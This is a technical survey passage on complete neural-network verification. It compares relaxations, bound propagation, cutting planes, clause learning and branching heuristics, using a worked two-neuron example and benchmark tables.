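De Palma and colleagues tested these solvers on the OVAL benchmark with BaBSR's branching rule. Active Set without added constraints is a solver for the triangle relaxation, which makes it a good control: it shares the code and the GPU. The "mixed" versions use this cheaper solver on subproblems that look easy and Active Set on the rest. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts after an hour:

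| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle only | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s; 9,472; 7% | 170 s; 1,873; 3% | 227 s; 2,302; 2% |
| Mixed, 100 iterations | 415 s; 10,449; 7% | 163 s; 2,402; 3% | 200 s; 2,710; 2% |
| Mixed, 600 iterations | 360 s; 4,806; 6% | 181 s; 1,404; 3% | 148 s; 1,062; 1% |
| Mixed, 1,650 iterations | 463 s; 7,485; 6% | 286 s; 1,635; 3% | 251 s; 1,119; 1% |
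| Gurobi with one added constraint per neuron | 949 s; 1,572; 15% | 762 s; 514; 6% | 800 s; 392; 2% |

The tighter relaxation cut the average time by half on Base and by two thirds on Wide, but by only a tenth on Deep. On Base, the triangle solver processed about 83 subproblems a second and Active Set about 22, so each tighter bound took nearly four times as long to compute. However, the average search with Active Set had only a seventh as many subproblems.

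Further tightening soon stopped reducing verification time. The verifier was slower with 1,650 iterations than with 100 on all three networks. Gurobi explored the fewest subproblems but was still the slowest on every network.

The mixed versions decide when to use the tighter bound by estimating the size of the remaining search tree. Suppose the bound must still rise by m, and each split raises it by i on average. A full binary tree then has about 2^(m/i + 1) − 1 subproblems. If the tighter method raises the bound by an extra g, the tree shrinks by a factor of about 2^(g/i). For m = 1, i = 0.1 and g = 0.3, it shrinks from 2,047 subproblems to 255, so the tighter method is worth using if it takes less than eight times as long per subproblem. The verifier measures g at the root and updates i during the search. When i is large, the faster method is the better choice.

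This estimate is a rough guide, since it assumes that all splits are equally useful and that the gain g is constant throughout the tree. Still, on Wide and Deep, the mixed version with 100 iterations did beat Active Set alone.

### Constraints on several neurons

In the running example, the triangles allow z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0 at x = 1. Each value is possible for its own neuron, but the pair is not. The inputs of the two neurons differ by exactly 1, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so

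z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1.

The spurious point violates this inequality. Adding it to the linear program gives

f = 1.25 − z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 1.25 − (1 + z₂) + 2z₂ = 0.25 + z₂ ≥ 0.25.

The root bound rises from −0.25 to 0.25, the exact minimum, and proves the property without any branching.

Methods such as kPoly (2019) find these inequalities systematically. They take a group of k neurons in one layer and consider each combination of phases. Within each combination, all k ReLUs are linear, so the possible values form a polyhedron. The relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains all these polyhedra. In the example, both neurons can be inactive, both can be active, or only neuron 1 can be active. The points (x, z₁, z₂) form three line segments with endpoints (−2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). All four endpoints satisfy z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1, so their convex hull does too.

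The gain comes entirely from constraints that relate the neurons' inputs. If the only constraints were that ẑ₁ lies in [−2, 2] and ẑ₂ in [−3, 1], every combination of the two would be possible, and the convex hull would be no tighter than the two separate triangles.

The computation required grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases, and a layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A verifier therefore has to keep groups small and use only some of them. PRIMA, by Müller and colleagues, approximates the convex hulls instead of computing them exactly, which makes it practical to use more groups.

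MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, brings these constraints into a complete search. They fit into bound propagation in the same way as β-CROWN's split constraints, with a multiplier for each. For the running example, the backward pass starts from

f ≥ 1.25 − z₁ + 2z₂ + γ(z₁ − z₂ − 1), with γ ≥ 0.

At γ = 1 the terms in z₁ cancel and leave 0.25 + z₂. Since z₂ is never negative, the bound is again 0.25.

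### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU can also be described exactly using a product of two variables. Let s = z − ẑ be the amount by which the output exceeds the input. Then z = ReLU(ẑ) if and only if z ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and zs = 0.

A semidefinite relaxation introduces a matrix with one entry for every product of two variables, so the condition zs = 0 becomes a linear equation in these entries. The entries need not equal the actual products, but the matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that the value it assigns to the square of any linear expression is at least zero. Because the matrix has entries for products of different neurons, it can relate neurons in the same layer.

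For the running example, the standard version of this relaxation still gives −0.25. Its matrix can be an average over impossible states, with weight ¾ on (x, z₁, z₂) = (2, 2, 0) and weight ¼ on (−2, 0, 0). The average is (1, 1.5, 0), the same spurious point as in the linear program.

The doubly non-negative relaxation adds one requirement: the product of any two non-negative quantities must have a non-negative entry. Here s₁ = z₁ − x and s₂ = z₂ − x + 1. In the average above, the entry for z₁s₂ is ¾ × 2 × (−1) = −1.5, so the new requirement rules it out. It also implies the two-neuron inequality. Let D = z₁ − z₂ − 1, which equals s₁ − s₂. Multiplying the two expressions, and using z₁s₁ = 0 and z₂s₂ = 0, gives

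D² = −z₁s₂ − z₂s₁ − D, so D = −D² − z₁s₂ − z₂s₁ ≤ 0.

Therefore z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1, and the bound is 0.25.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, found this relaxation to be exact in all but two test instances, while the standard one became looser as networks grew. But they tested only small networks with two inputs and random weights, and leave open whether the result holds for larger, trained ones.

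The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which grows with the square of the number of neurons. Each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's width. In one timing test, the direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues instead write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. Y is much smaller than the full matrix, but factoring it this way makes the problem non-convex.

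The factorised method lacks an anytime bound because a local optimum may lie above the relaxation's true minimum, so it is not a valid lower bound until a separate calculation proves that it is global. Zhang and colleagues give such a calculation, which never certified a suboptimal solution in their tests. However, it is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so for now the proof takes as much computation as the factorisation avoids.

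SDP-FO, a solver from 2020, applied the standard SDP relaxation to image networks using a first-order method on GPUs. According to Wang and colleagues, it needs two to three GPU hours per property. Checking 200 images takes about 5,400 GPU hours.

### Many cheap subproblems

A complete verifier can stop early and return the lowest bound among its open subproblems. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN this way and compared it with SDP-FO and PRIMA on networks from the SDP-FO paper. The perturbations were up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of images verified and, where listed, the average time per image:

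| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4%; over 20 h | 44.5%; 136 s | 70.5%; 21 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8%; over 25 h | 38.0%; 344 s | 46.5%; 32 s | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 39.6%; over 25 h | 41.5%; 4.8 s | 44.0%; 5.8 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 40.0%; over 25 h | 45.0%; 4.9 s | 46.0%; 5.6 s | 49.5% |

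On the MNIST network, solving thousands of subproblems with loose relaxations took seconds and verified far more images than solving one semidefinite relaxation, which took most of a day. PRIMA came closer, and on two of these networks it was slightly faster than β-CROWN, though it used 20 processor cores alongside its GPU and β-CROWN used one core.

The SDP-FO figures, which come from the SDP-FO paper, may understate what the relaxation can verify. On CNN-A-Adv-4, SDP-FO verified fewer images than plain CROWN, and Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes fails to converge. The comparison therefore fairly tests the tools available in 2021, but it is weaker evidence of what semidefinite relaxations could achieve with a better solver.

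β-CROWN also verified more images than methods that use tighter constraints on single or multiple neurons. On the MNIST ConvSmall network, kPoly verified 34.7% of images, OptC2V 43.6%, PRIMA 59.8% and β-CROWN 72.7%. Attacks showed that at most 73.2% could be verified. β-CROWN was also the fastest of the four, at 7 seconds per image. On four small fully connected networks, however, Wang and colleagues supplemented its fast bounds with tighter ones. They set aside 80% of the allotted time to compute some of the intermediate bounds with a mixed-integer solver before any branching, because starting with tighter bounds helped.

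The OVAL results compare β-CROWN and Active Set under the same branching rule. On the Wide network, Wang and colleagues report that Active Set needed 2,233 subproblems and 166 seconds. β-CROWN needed almost a hundred times as many subproblems but took only 118 seconds, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Both timed out on 3% of the properties. On the Base network, the timeout rates were 6% and 7%. Solving each subproblem faster made the typical proof much faster, but settled few additional hard cases on these two networks.

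Loose bounds that are fast to compute can be preferable because splitting adds precision only to subproblems that are still unresolved, and a GPU can process thousands of subproblems together. A tighter relaxation takes extra time on every subproblem, including those that a loose bound would have settled. But each split fixes only one neuron, so if the gap comes from small errors in hundreds of neurons, the tree grows exponentially before the bound reaches zero, and no realistic increase in processing speed can offset that growth.

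### Euclidean perturbations

A relaxation tighter than the triangle is worth the extra computation when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of to each pixel. The allowed inputs then form a ball, but interval-based methods enclose the possible inputs of each layer in a box. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is a factor of 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

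SDP-CROWN (2025) keeps the backward pass of bound propagation but uses a semidefinite relaxation to improve the linear bounds at each layer. It encloses the inputs of a ReLU layer in both a box and an axis-aligned ellipsoid. A linear lower bound only has to hold where the two overlap, so its constant term can be higher. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, identify two remaining sources of looseness. First, a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN must enclose the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one, which can be much too wide when the tilted one is narrow. Second, SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's slopes, which suit the box better than the overlap.

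Their own method describes the region as the exact image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights, and optimises the slopes freely. This requires an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of a large matrix. They use the largest row sum of absolute values as the bound, after a rescaling that they also optimise, which avoids a computationally demanding semidefinite constraint. In convolutional layers most of the matrix entries are zero, so the calculation stays fast on a GPU.

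The table compares the methods under Euclidean perturbations, with a limit of 150 seconds per image for the methods that branch. Of the three networks, only ConvLarge was trained to keep its output from changing quickly.

| Network | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0%; 150 s | 79.5%; 33 s | 82.5%; 5 s | 82.5%; 7 s | 84.0% |
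| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 2.5%; 147 s | 33.0%; 8 s | 90.5%; 4 s | 96.5%; 7 s | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 12.5%; 122 s | 9.0%; 8 s | 39.5%; 25 s | 49.0%; 49 s | 63.5% |

The tighter relaxation is clearly better here, even without branching. On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN came within 6 percentage points of the attack limit for per-pixel perturbations, but it falls 51 points short for Euclidean ones. BICCOS, a verifier that also adds inequalities found during the search, reaches only 13.5%.

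Branching still helps once the relaxation is tight enough, adding almost 10 points on CNN-A-Adv. To limit the computation per subproblem, Chiu and colleagues optimise the multipliers of the affine-image constraint only at the root and then hold them fixed. The verifier computes the most computationally demanding part of the bound once and reuses it throughout the tree, while each subproblem adjusts its slopes, split multipliers and other variables that take little compute to update.

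## How do cutting planes and learned conflicts shrink the search?

The verifiers described so far bound each subproblem separately. After settling one, they discard the proof, even if the same reasoning would settle many others. Integer programming solvers keep such information as cuts, which are extra linear inequalities, and satisfiability solvers keep it as clauses, which are logical statements that rule out combinations of phases. Verifiers that use fast bound propagation have adopted both since 2022.

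### A 0/1 variable for each unstable ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. It can describe a ReLU network exactly. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable p, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·p, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − p), with p equal to 0 or 1.

If p = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ ẑ, so z = ẑ. If p = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0.

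A solver relaxes this program by letting p take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then require p ≥ z/u and p ≤ 1 − (z − ẑ)/|l|, and some p satisfies both exactly when z lies on or below the top edge of the triangle. The relaxation is therefore the triangle relaxation with an extra variable, and the root bound of the running example is still −0.25. At the spurious solution, x = 1 with z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0, p₁ must be 0.75, while p₂ can take any value from 0 to 1.

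A cut is a linear inequality in any of these variables that shrinks the relaxed problem without removing any counterexamples. A classical cut removes solutions with fractional p and keeps every solution in which each p is 0 or 1. Multi-neuron constraints fixed in advance are a limited kind of cut because they relate a few neurons in one layer and don't involve p.

### Cuts in the backward pass

GCP-CROWN, the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, brings arbitrary cuts into bound propagation. Any cut has the form

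h·ẑ + g·z + q·p ≤ d,

where ẑ, z and p may come from any layer. The method gives the cut a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and adds γ(h·ẑ + g·z + q·p − d) to the inequality that CROWN carries backwards. By weak duality, the bound stays valid. The parts with z and ẑ join the existing coefficients when the pass reaches their layer, just as β-CROWN's split multipliers do. In fact, a split constraint is a cut with a single non-zero entry in h.

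The part with p needs a new rule, because p doesn't appear in ordinary bound propagation. Suppose an unstable neuron's output has the coefficient −C, with C > 0. The pass then needs an upper bound on z, and the mixed-integer formulation offers two, u·p and ẑ − l(1 − p). GCP-CROWN mixes them, with weight π on ẑ − l(1 − p) and weight C − π on u·p, where

π = (uC − γq)/(u − l), cut off at 0 and C.

This choice makes the terms in p cancel, unless the cut-off applies, in which case the pass uses whichever of p = 0 and p = 1 gives the lower value. If q = 0, the rule reproduces the top edge of the triangle. (The published theorem has a plus sign before γq, but the lemma behind it gives the minus sign used here.)

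Take the cut p₁ ≥ 1 in the running example, or −p₁ ≤ −1 in the standard form. Neuron 1 has C = 1, u = 2 and l = −2, so π = (2 + γ)/4:

| γ | π | Inequality for f(x) | Best α | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | 0.25 − 0.5x + 2α(x − 1) | ¼ | −0.25 |
| 1 | ¾ | 0.75 − 0.75x + 2α(x − 1) | ⅜ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 − x + 2α(x − 1) | ½ | 0.25 |

At γ = 2, the inequality is the same as for the child in which neuron 1 is active.

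The verifier optimises γ and the slopes α together by gradient steps. The formula for π keeps each pass fast, but it does not account for how π affects earlier layers. Even with the best α and γ, the bound may therefore be lower than the exact minimum of the linear program with cuts.

### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with its own branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier collects any new cuts at each iteration. CPLEX derives the cuts for the original problem, before any splits, so they hold in every subproblem. If it finds none, the verifier behaves like β-CROWN.

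They tested this on the OVAL benchmark with an hour per property. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN used the same branching rule, which is newer than BaBSR's. The middle column shows Gurobi solving the mixed-integer program by itself, using α-CROWN's intermediate bounds. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts:

| Network | β-CROWN | Gurobi | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
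| Base | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 336 s; 8,523; 3% | 4.1 s; 2,581; 0% |
| Wide | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 204 s; 2,030; 0% | 3.0 s; 2,095; 0% |
| Deep | 5.7 s; 41; 0% | 77 s; 1,364; 0% | 3.9 s; 111; 0% |

Three timeouts account for most of β-CROWN's average time on Base. Without them, the average is between 10 and 11 seconds, so the cuts made a typical proof two to three times as fast. The cuts helped more by settling the few properties that β-CROWN could not settle in an hour. On Deep, they could help little because β-CROWN already needed only 41 subproblems on average.

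Zhang and colleagues also examined the cuts on 39 hard properties from a later OVAL set. The verifier used an average of 1,683 cuts per property, which raised the average root bound by 0.51 from −2.54 and proved four properties without branching. The other 35 still needed splits, but each search started with a bound closer to zero. More than 99% of the cuts related variables from several layers, and all of them included at least one p. Earlier bound propagation methods could not have used them. With these cuts the verifier proved 23 of the set's 30 properties, while the best tools in the 2021 competition had proved 11.

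The weakness of this approach is that cplex must solve the linear relaxation of the whole network before it can derive these cuts, and bound propagation was meant to replace that slow computation. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, ran cplex on image networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters. It could not solve the first relaxation within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. GCP-CROWN verified 119 problems on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same number as β-CROWN, and 134 on TinyImageNet, where β-CROWN verified 135. On both benchmarks, GCP-CROWN took about 3 to 4 seconds longer on average than β-CROWN.

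### Cuts from verified subproblems

Zhou and colleagues' own method, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the search tree and needs no solver. Each verified subproblem proves that no counterexample has a certain combination of phases. If S⁺ is the set of neurons split to their active side and S⁻ the set split to their inactive side, the inequality

Σ (i in S⁺) pᵢ − Σ (i in S⁻) pᵢ ≤ |S⁺| − 1

excludes this combination and no other.

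In the running example, the subproblem "neuron 1 inactive" has a bound of 1.25. It yields the cut −p₁ ≤ −1, or p₁ ≥ 1, which lifted the root bound to 0.25 in the table above. The impossible pair "neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active" yields p₂ ≤ p₁. This cut is also valid, but it leaves the root bound at −0.25 because the spurious solution, with p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0, satisfies it.

Unlike a classical cut, p₁ ≥ 1 removes real runs of the network, namely all those with x below 0. None of these runs is a counterexample, because f is 1.25 on all of them. But the new root bound applies only to the remaining inputs, so the full proof also depends on the subproblem that produced the cut.

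A cut taken directly from a verified subproblem has no effect elsewhere in the same tree, because every other open subproblem took the opposite phase at some split on the verified path, and that phase alone satisfies the inequality. Suppose the verifier splits neuron 2 first and then splits neuron 1 in the active child. The impossible pair, neuron 2 active and neuron 1 inactive, appears and yields the cut p₂ ≤ p₁. Its sibling already has p₁ = 1, and every subproblem on the other side of the tree has p₂ = 0, so they all satisfy the cut already.

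BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut before using it:

1. Take a verified subproblem and score each of its splits by how much the bound rose when the verifier added it.
2. Keep every split whose multiplier is positive. Among the rest, drop those with scores in the lower half.
3. Recompute the bound with only the remaining splits. If it is still non-negative, turn these splits into a cut.
4. Add the cut to all open subproblems.

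The verifier can drop the split on neuron 2 from the impossible pair, because the subproblem with only neuron 1 inactive already has a bound of 1.25. The cut then becomes p₁ ≥ 1, which raises the bound of the open subproblem with neuron 2 inactive from −0.25 to 0.25 and completes the proof.

However, the rule in step 2 would miss this chance. In β-CROWN's proof for the pair, the constraint on neuron 2 has a multiplier of at least 1.5, so BICCOS would keep that split. A positive multiplier only means that this proof used the split, and another proof may not need it. A multiplier of zero doesn't guarantee that the split can be dropped, because splitting a neuron also replaces its triangle with a straight line, and the proof may rely on that. BICCOS therefore checks the bound again in step 3.

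Zhou and colleagues also had to extend GCP-CROWN, which did not handle splits on neurons whose p appears in a cut. In their version, splitting a neuron fixes its p at 0 or 1, so the p term in the cut becomes a constant. All subproblems can then share one list of cuts.

A cut from one tree can also help in another, even if the cut isn't shortened. Before the main search, BICCOS can briefly grow several trees that begin with different splits and apply the cuts from each tree to all of them. Suppose a tree that begins with neuron 1 yields p₂ ≤ p₁. In a tree that begins with neuron 2, the active child has p₂ = 1, so the cut forces p₁ = 1. This raises the child's bound from −0.25 to 0.25 without another split. After this phase, the verifier continues with the tree it has expanded most often and keeps the cuts from every tree.

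### How much each part of BICCOS contributed

Zhou and colleagues compared several configurations under the same branching rule. "Basic" uses shortened cuts from one tree. "Automatic" decides from the size of the problem whether to add multi-tree search, cuts from cplex, or both. Each cell gives the percentage of problems verified:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Basic | Basic with multi-tree | Automatic |
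|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| OVAL (2022) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The cuts from verified subproblems helped on every benchmark in the table, including the two on which CPLEX produced no cuts. On the MNIST network, they were enough to verify every image for which an attack had not found a counterexample. But on the small OVAL networks, CPLEX's cuts were clearly stronger, and using both kinds gave the best result.

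The evidence for multi-tree search is weak. Adding it alone raised the result on CNN-B-Adv from 52.0% to 52.5%. The 54.5% that Zhou and colleagues cite as evidence that it significantly improves performance comes from the automatic configuration, which can also use cplex's cuts. Across the ten benchmarks in the full comparison, multi-tree search verified more problems on two, fewer on four and the same number on four. No configuration used unshortened cuts, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of shortening, although shortening seems essential given the argument about a single tree.

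BICCOS usually reduced the number of subproblems. On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, the number fell from 63,810 with β-CROWN to 18,614 with the basic BICCOS configuration and 9,903 with the automatic one. On TinyImageNet, it hardly changed, from 907 with β-CROWN to 903 with the basic configuration. On CNN-A-Mix-4, it rose from 1,566 to 26,609, perhaps because the BICCOS average includes hard problems that β-CROWN never finished.

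Multi-tree search takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard problems. These times are small when the time limit is several minutes, but with a very short limit the cuts may save less time than these steps take.

The BICCOS cuts are also useful without GPU-based bound propagation. Zhou and colleagues added them to a mixed-integer solver and compared it with Venus2, a verifier that uses the same kind of solver with its own cuts based on neuron dependencies. Verification was faster with the BICCOS cuts on all four benchmarks tested.

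### Clause learning

Satisfiability solvers have long used a similar idea, called conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial assignment of true and false values fails, the solver identifies which choices caused the failure and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built a verifier called NeuralSAT around it. DPLL(T) is the standard design for solvers that combine logic with another theory, such as arithmetic. NeuralSAT has one true-or-false variable per neuron for its phase, and uses bound propagation and linear programming to check whether the phases chosen so far leave room for a counterexample. On the running example it could proceed as follows:

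1. It chooses "neuron 1 inactive". The bound is 1.25, so no counterexample exists there, and this is a conflict.
2. It learns the clause "neuron 1 is active" and undoes its choice.
3. The clause now fixes neuron 1 as active. The bound is 0.25, which is another conflict. No choices remain to undo, so the property holds.

A longer conflict gives a longer clause. For example, the impossible pair gives "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive", which is logically equivalent to the cut p₂ ≤ p₁. If the search later makes neuron 2 active, the clause immediately forces neuron 1 to be active.

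A cut can take effect earlier in the search than a clause. A clause with ten parts has no effect until the search has contradicted nine of them, and then it fixes the tenth. As Zhou and colleagues argue, a cut can tighten the bound of a subproblem before any of the cut's neurons has been split, because it also restricts fractional values of p. But checking a clause takes almost no time, while each cut adds a multiplier that the verifier must optimise in every subproblem.

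A clause that lists every split on a path is of no use in the rest of the same tree, just like an unshortened cut. When the search seems stuck, NeuralSAT can restart by clearing all its choices, keeping the learned clauses and searching in a different order. Restarts therefore serve much the same purpose as the extra trees in BICCOS. According to Duong and colleagues, clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. Their early prototype came second to α,β-CROWN on problems from the verification competition.

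### When a conflict remains valid for another query

Users often verify many similar properties of one network. For example, to find the largest perturbation that leaves a classification unchanged, a program may run a binary search over perturbation sizes and call the verifier for each one. Most verifiers reuse nothing from earlier queries.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a conflict carries over from one query to another. The new query must concern the same network, its input region must lie inside the old one, and every output that violates the new property must also violate the old one. Every counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so a combination of phases that had no counterexamples in the old query has none in the new one.

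In the running example, the conflict "neuron 1 inactive" remains valid if the input range shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2]. It fails if the property changes from f(x) ≥ 0 to f(x) ≥ 1.3, because f is 1.25 wherever neuron 1 is inactive. The impossible pair remains a valid conflict for any property and any input range, because no number is both at most 0 and at least 1.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this reuse to Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. A satisfiability solver holds the inherited conflicts and checks each subproblem against them. They tried it on three tasks:

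| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest safe perturbation, 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s; 160 solved | 233.5 s; 185 solved |
| Spacecraft docking, 491 queries split by input range | 84.1 s; 489 solved | 43.9 s; 491 solved |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign label | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels |

In the perturbation task, a query can inherit conflicts only from earlier queries with larger perturbations. In the docking task, the verifier halves the input range whenever it runs out of time, and both halves inherit every conflict found so far. The inherited conflicts pruned a subproblem or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average, yet verification was 1.9 times as fast. A single conflict near the root can remove a large part of the tree.

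Reusing conflicts hardly helped with the traffic signs, where only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could inherit. The figures in the table cover only those 70. During the first 20 seconds, recording conflicts sometimes put the new method slightly behind.

### Looking for facts before they are needed

BICCOS and clause learning wait until the search has proved something. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for facts in advance. Before the search begins, their method fixes each unstable ReLU first as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bounding pass each time. (Other verifiers use similar trial splits to choose which neuron to split.) A trial can have three useful results:

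- If the pass rules out all counterexamples, the neuron must have the opposite phase. In the example, a trial with neuron 1 inactive shows that neuron 1 must be active.
- If the pass fixes the phase of another neuron, the method records an implication. A trial with neuron 2 active restricts x to at least 1, so neuron 1 must be active too. Equivalently, if neuron 1 is inactive, so is neuron 2.
- Every input falls under one of a neuron's two trials. For any other neuron, the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds are therefore valid everywhere. Suppose again that the example's output feeds a third ReLU. Its input is at least 1.25 if neuron 1 is inactive and at least 0.25 if neuron 1 is active. The third ReLU is therefore always active, although α-CROWN's bounds of −0.25 and 2.25 left it unstable.

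During the search, a satisfiability solver checks each subproblem against the recorded facts. The implications also help shorten cuts. A cut that contains both "neuron 1 inactive" and "neuron 2 inactive" can drop the second, because the first implies it. If this does not shorten the cut enough, the method fixes the cut's phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most in the trials, and stops as soon as a quick pass finds a contradiction. The phases fixed up to that point form a shorter cut. When the search establishes new phases for the whole problem, the method can repeat the trials.

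Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou, which already learned clauses, and to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved and how many counterexamples it found by branch and bound or by an attack:

| Verifier and benchmark | Proofs before | Proofs after | Counterexamples before | Counterexamples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, aircraft networks | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
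| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 70 | 70 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 43 | 43 |

Marabou gained far more than α,β-CROWN. This may be partly because Marabou bounds its subproblems on CPU cores, so avoiding one saves more time. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN's average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but its average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. On TinyImageNet, it explored slightly more subproblems than before.

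On SafeNLP, the 24 extra proofs came with 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute the loss to chance, since the new facts change the search order and may delay the subproblem that contains a counterexample. α,β-CROWN avoided this problem on these benchmarks because its initial attack found all the counterexamples before branching began.

The trials took between 0.2% and 6% of α,β-CROWN's running time. They took 2.6% of Marabou's on the aircraft networks and less than 0.1% on SafeNLP, but 19.2% on MNIST, where they took several minutes on a few problems.

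Davis and Wu counted how often each part of their method succeeded, but the gain from each part is unknown because they did not switch the parts off one by one. Attempts to shorten a cut succeeded at least 93% of the time in Marabou, but 16% to 47% of the time in α,β-CROWN, where BICCOS had often shortened the cut already. The logical check discarded about 1% of the subproblems it examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN.

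## Which neuron should be split next, and which subproblem explored first?

The size of the search tree also depends on which neuron the verifier splits at each step. In the running example, splitting neuron 1 first proves the property with 3 subproblems. Splitting neuron 2 first leaves both children with a bound of −0.25 if the verifier keeps the root's intermediate bounds. It must then split neuron 1 in each child, for a total of 7 subproblems. The order in which the verifier explores open subproblems can matter too, mainly when the property is false.

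### Strong branching

Strong branching is a simple but slow way to choose a split in integer programming. The solver tries every available split, computes a bound for both children, and keeps the split whose worse child has the highest bound. It uses the worse child because a split that improves only one child leaves the solver with almost the same problem as before.

In the example, the triangle relaxation gives bounds of 1.25 and 0.25 for the children of neuron 1 and −0.25 for both children of neuron 2, so strong branching picks neuron 1.

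On a real network, the trials take far longer than the split saves. The OVAL Base network has 3,172 ReLUs, so choosing one split could require computing up to 6,344 bounds, and choosing the next could require almost as many. With the linear programming solver that BaBSR used, the trials for one split on a network with 1,226 ReLUs could take about seven minutes.

To choose which input to split, Bunel and colleagues had replaced the linear program with Wong and Kolter's fast bound, which they computed for both halves of each input's range. Even this was too slow for choosing a ReLU, because a network usually has many more ReLUs than inputs.

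### The BaBSR score

BaBSR scores all the ReLUs after a single backward pass, which uses Wong and Kolter's linear bounds on the ReLUs to derive an inequality f(x) ≥ a·x + c. It estimates how much splitting each ReLU would change c, ignoring any effect on the coefficients of earlier layers.

Let λ be the neuron's coefficient in this pass with its sign reversed, b its bias, and s = u/(u − l) the slope of the triangle's top edge. The score is

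| max{0, λb} − sλb − s|l|·max{λ, 0} |.

The 0 in the first maximum stands for the inactive child and λb for the active child. The other two terms come from the relaxed neuron that the split removes. If the highest score is below a threshold, BaBSR uses a backup score, s|l|·max{λ, 0}. This is the neuron's coefficient times the largest gap between the top edge and the ReLU.

In the example, neuron 1 has λ = 1, b = 0 and s = ½, so its score is |0 − 0 − 1| = 1. Neuron 2 has λ = −2, b = −1 and s = ¼, so its score is |2 − 0.5 − 0| = 1.5. BaBSR therefore splits neuron 2 and needs 7 subproblems.

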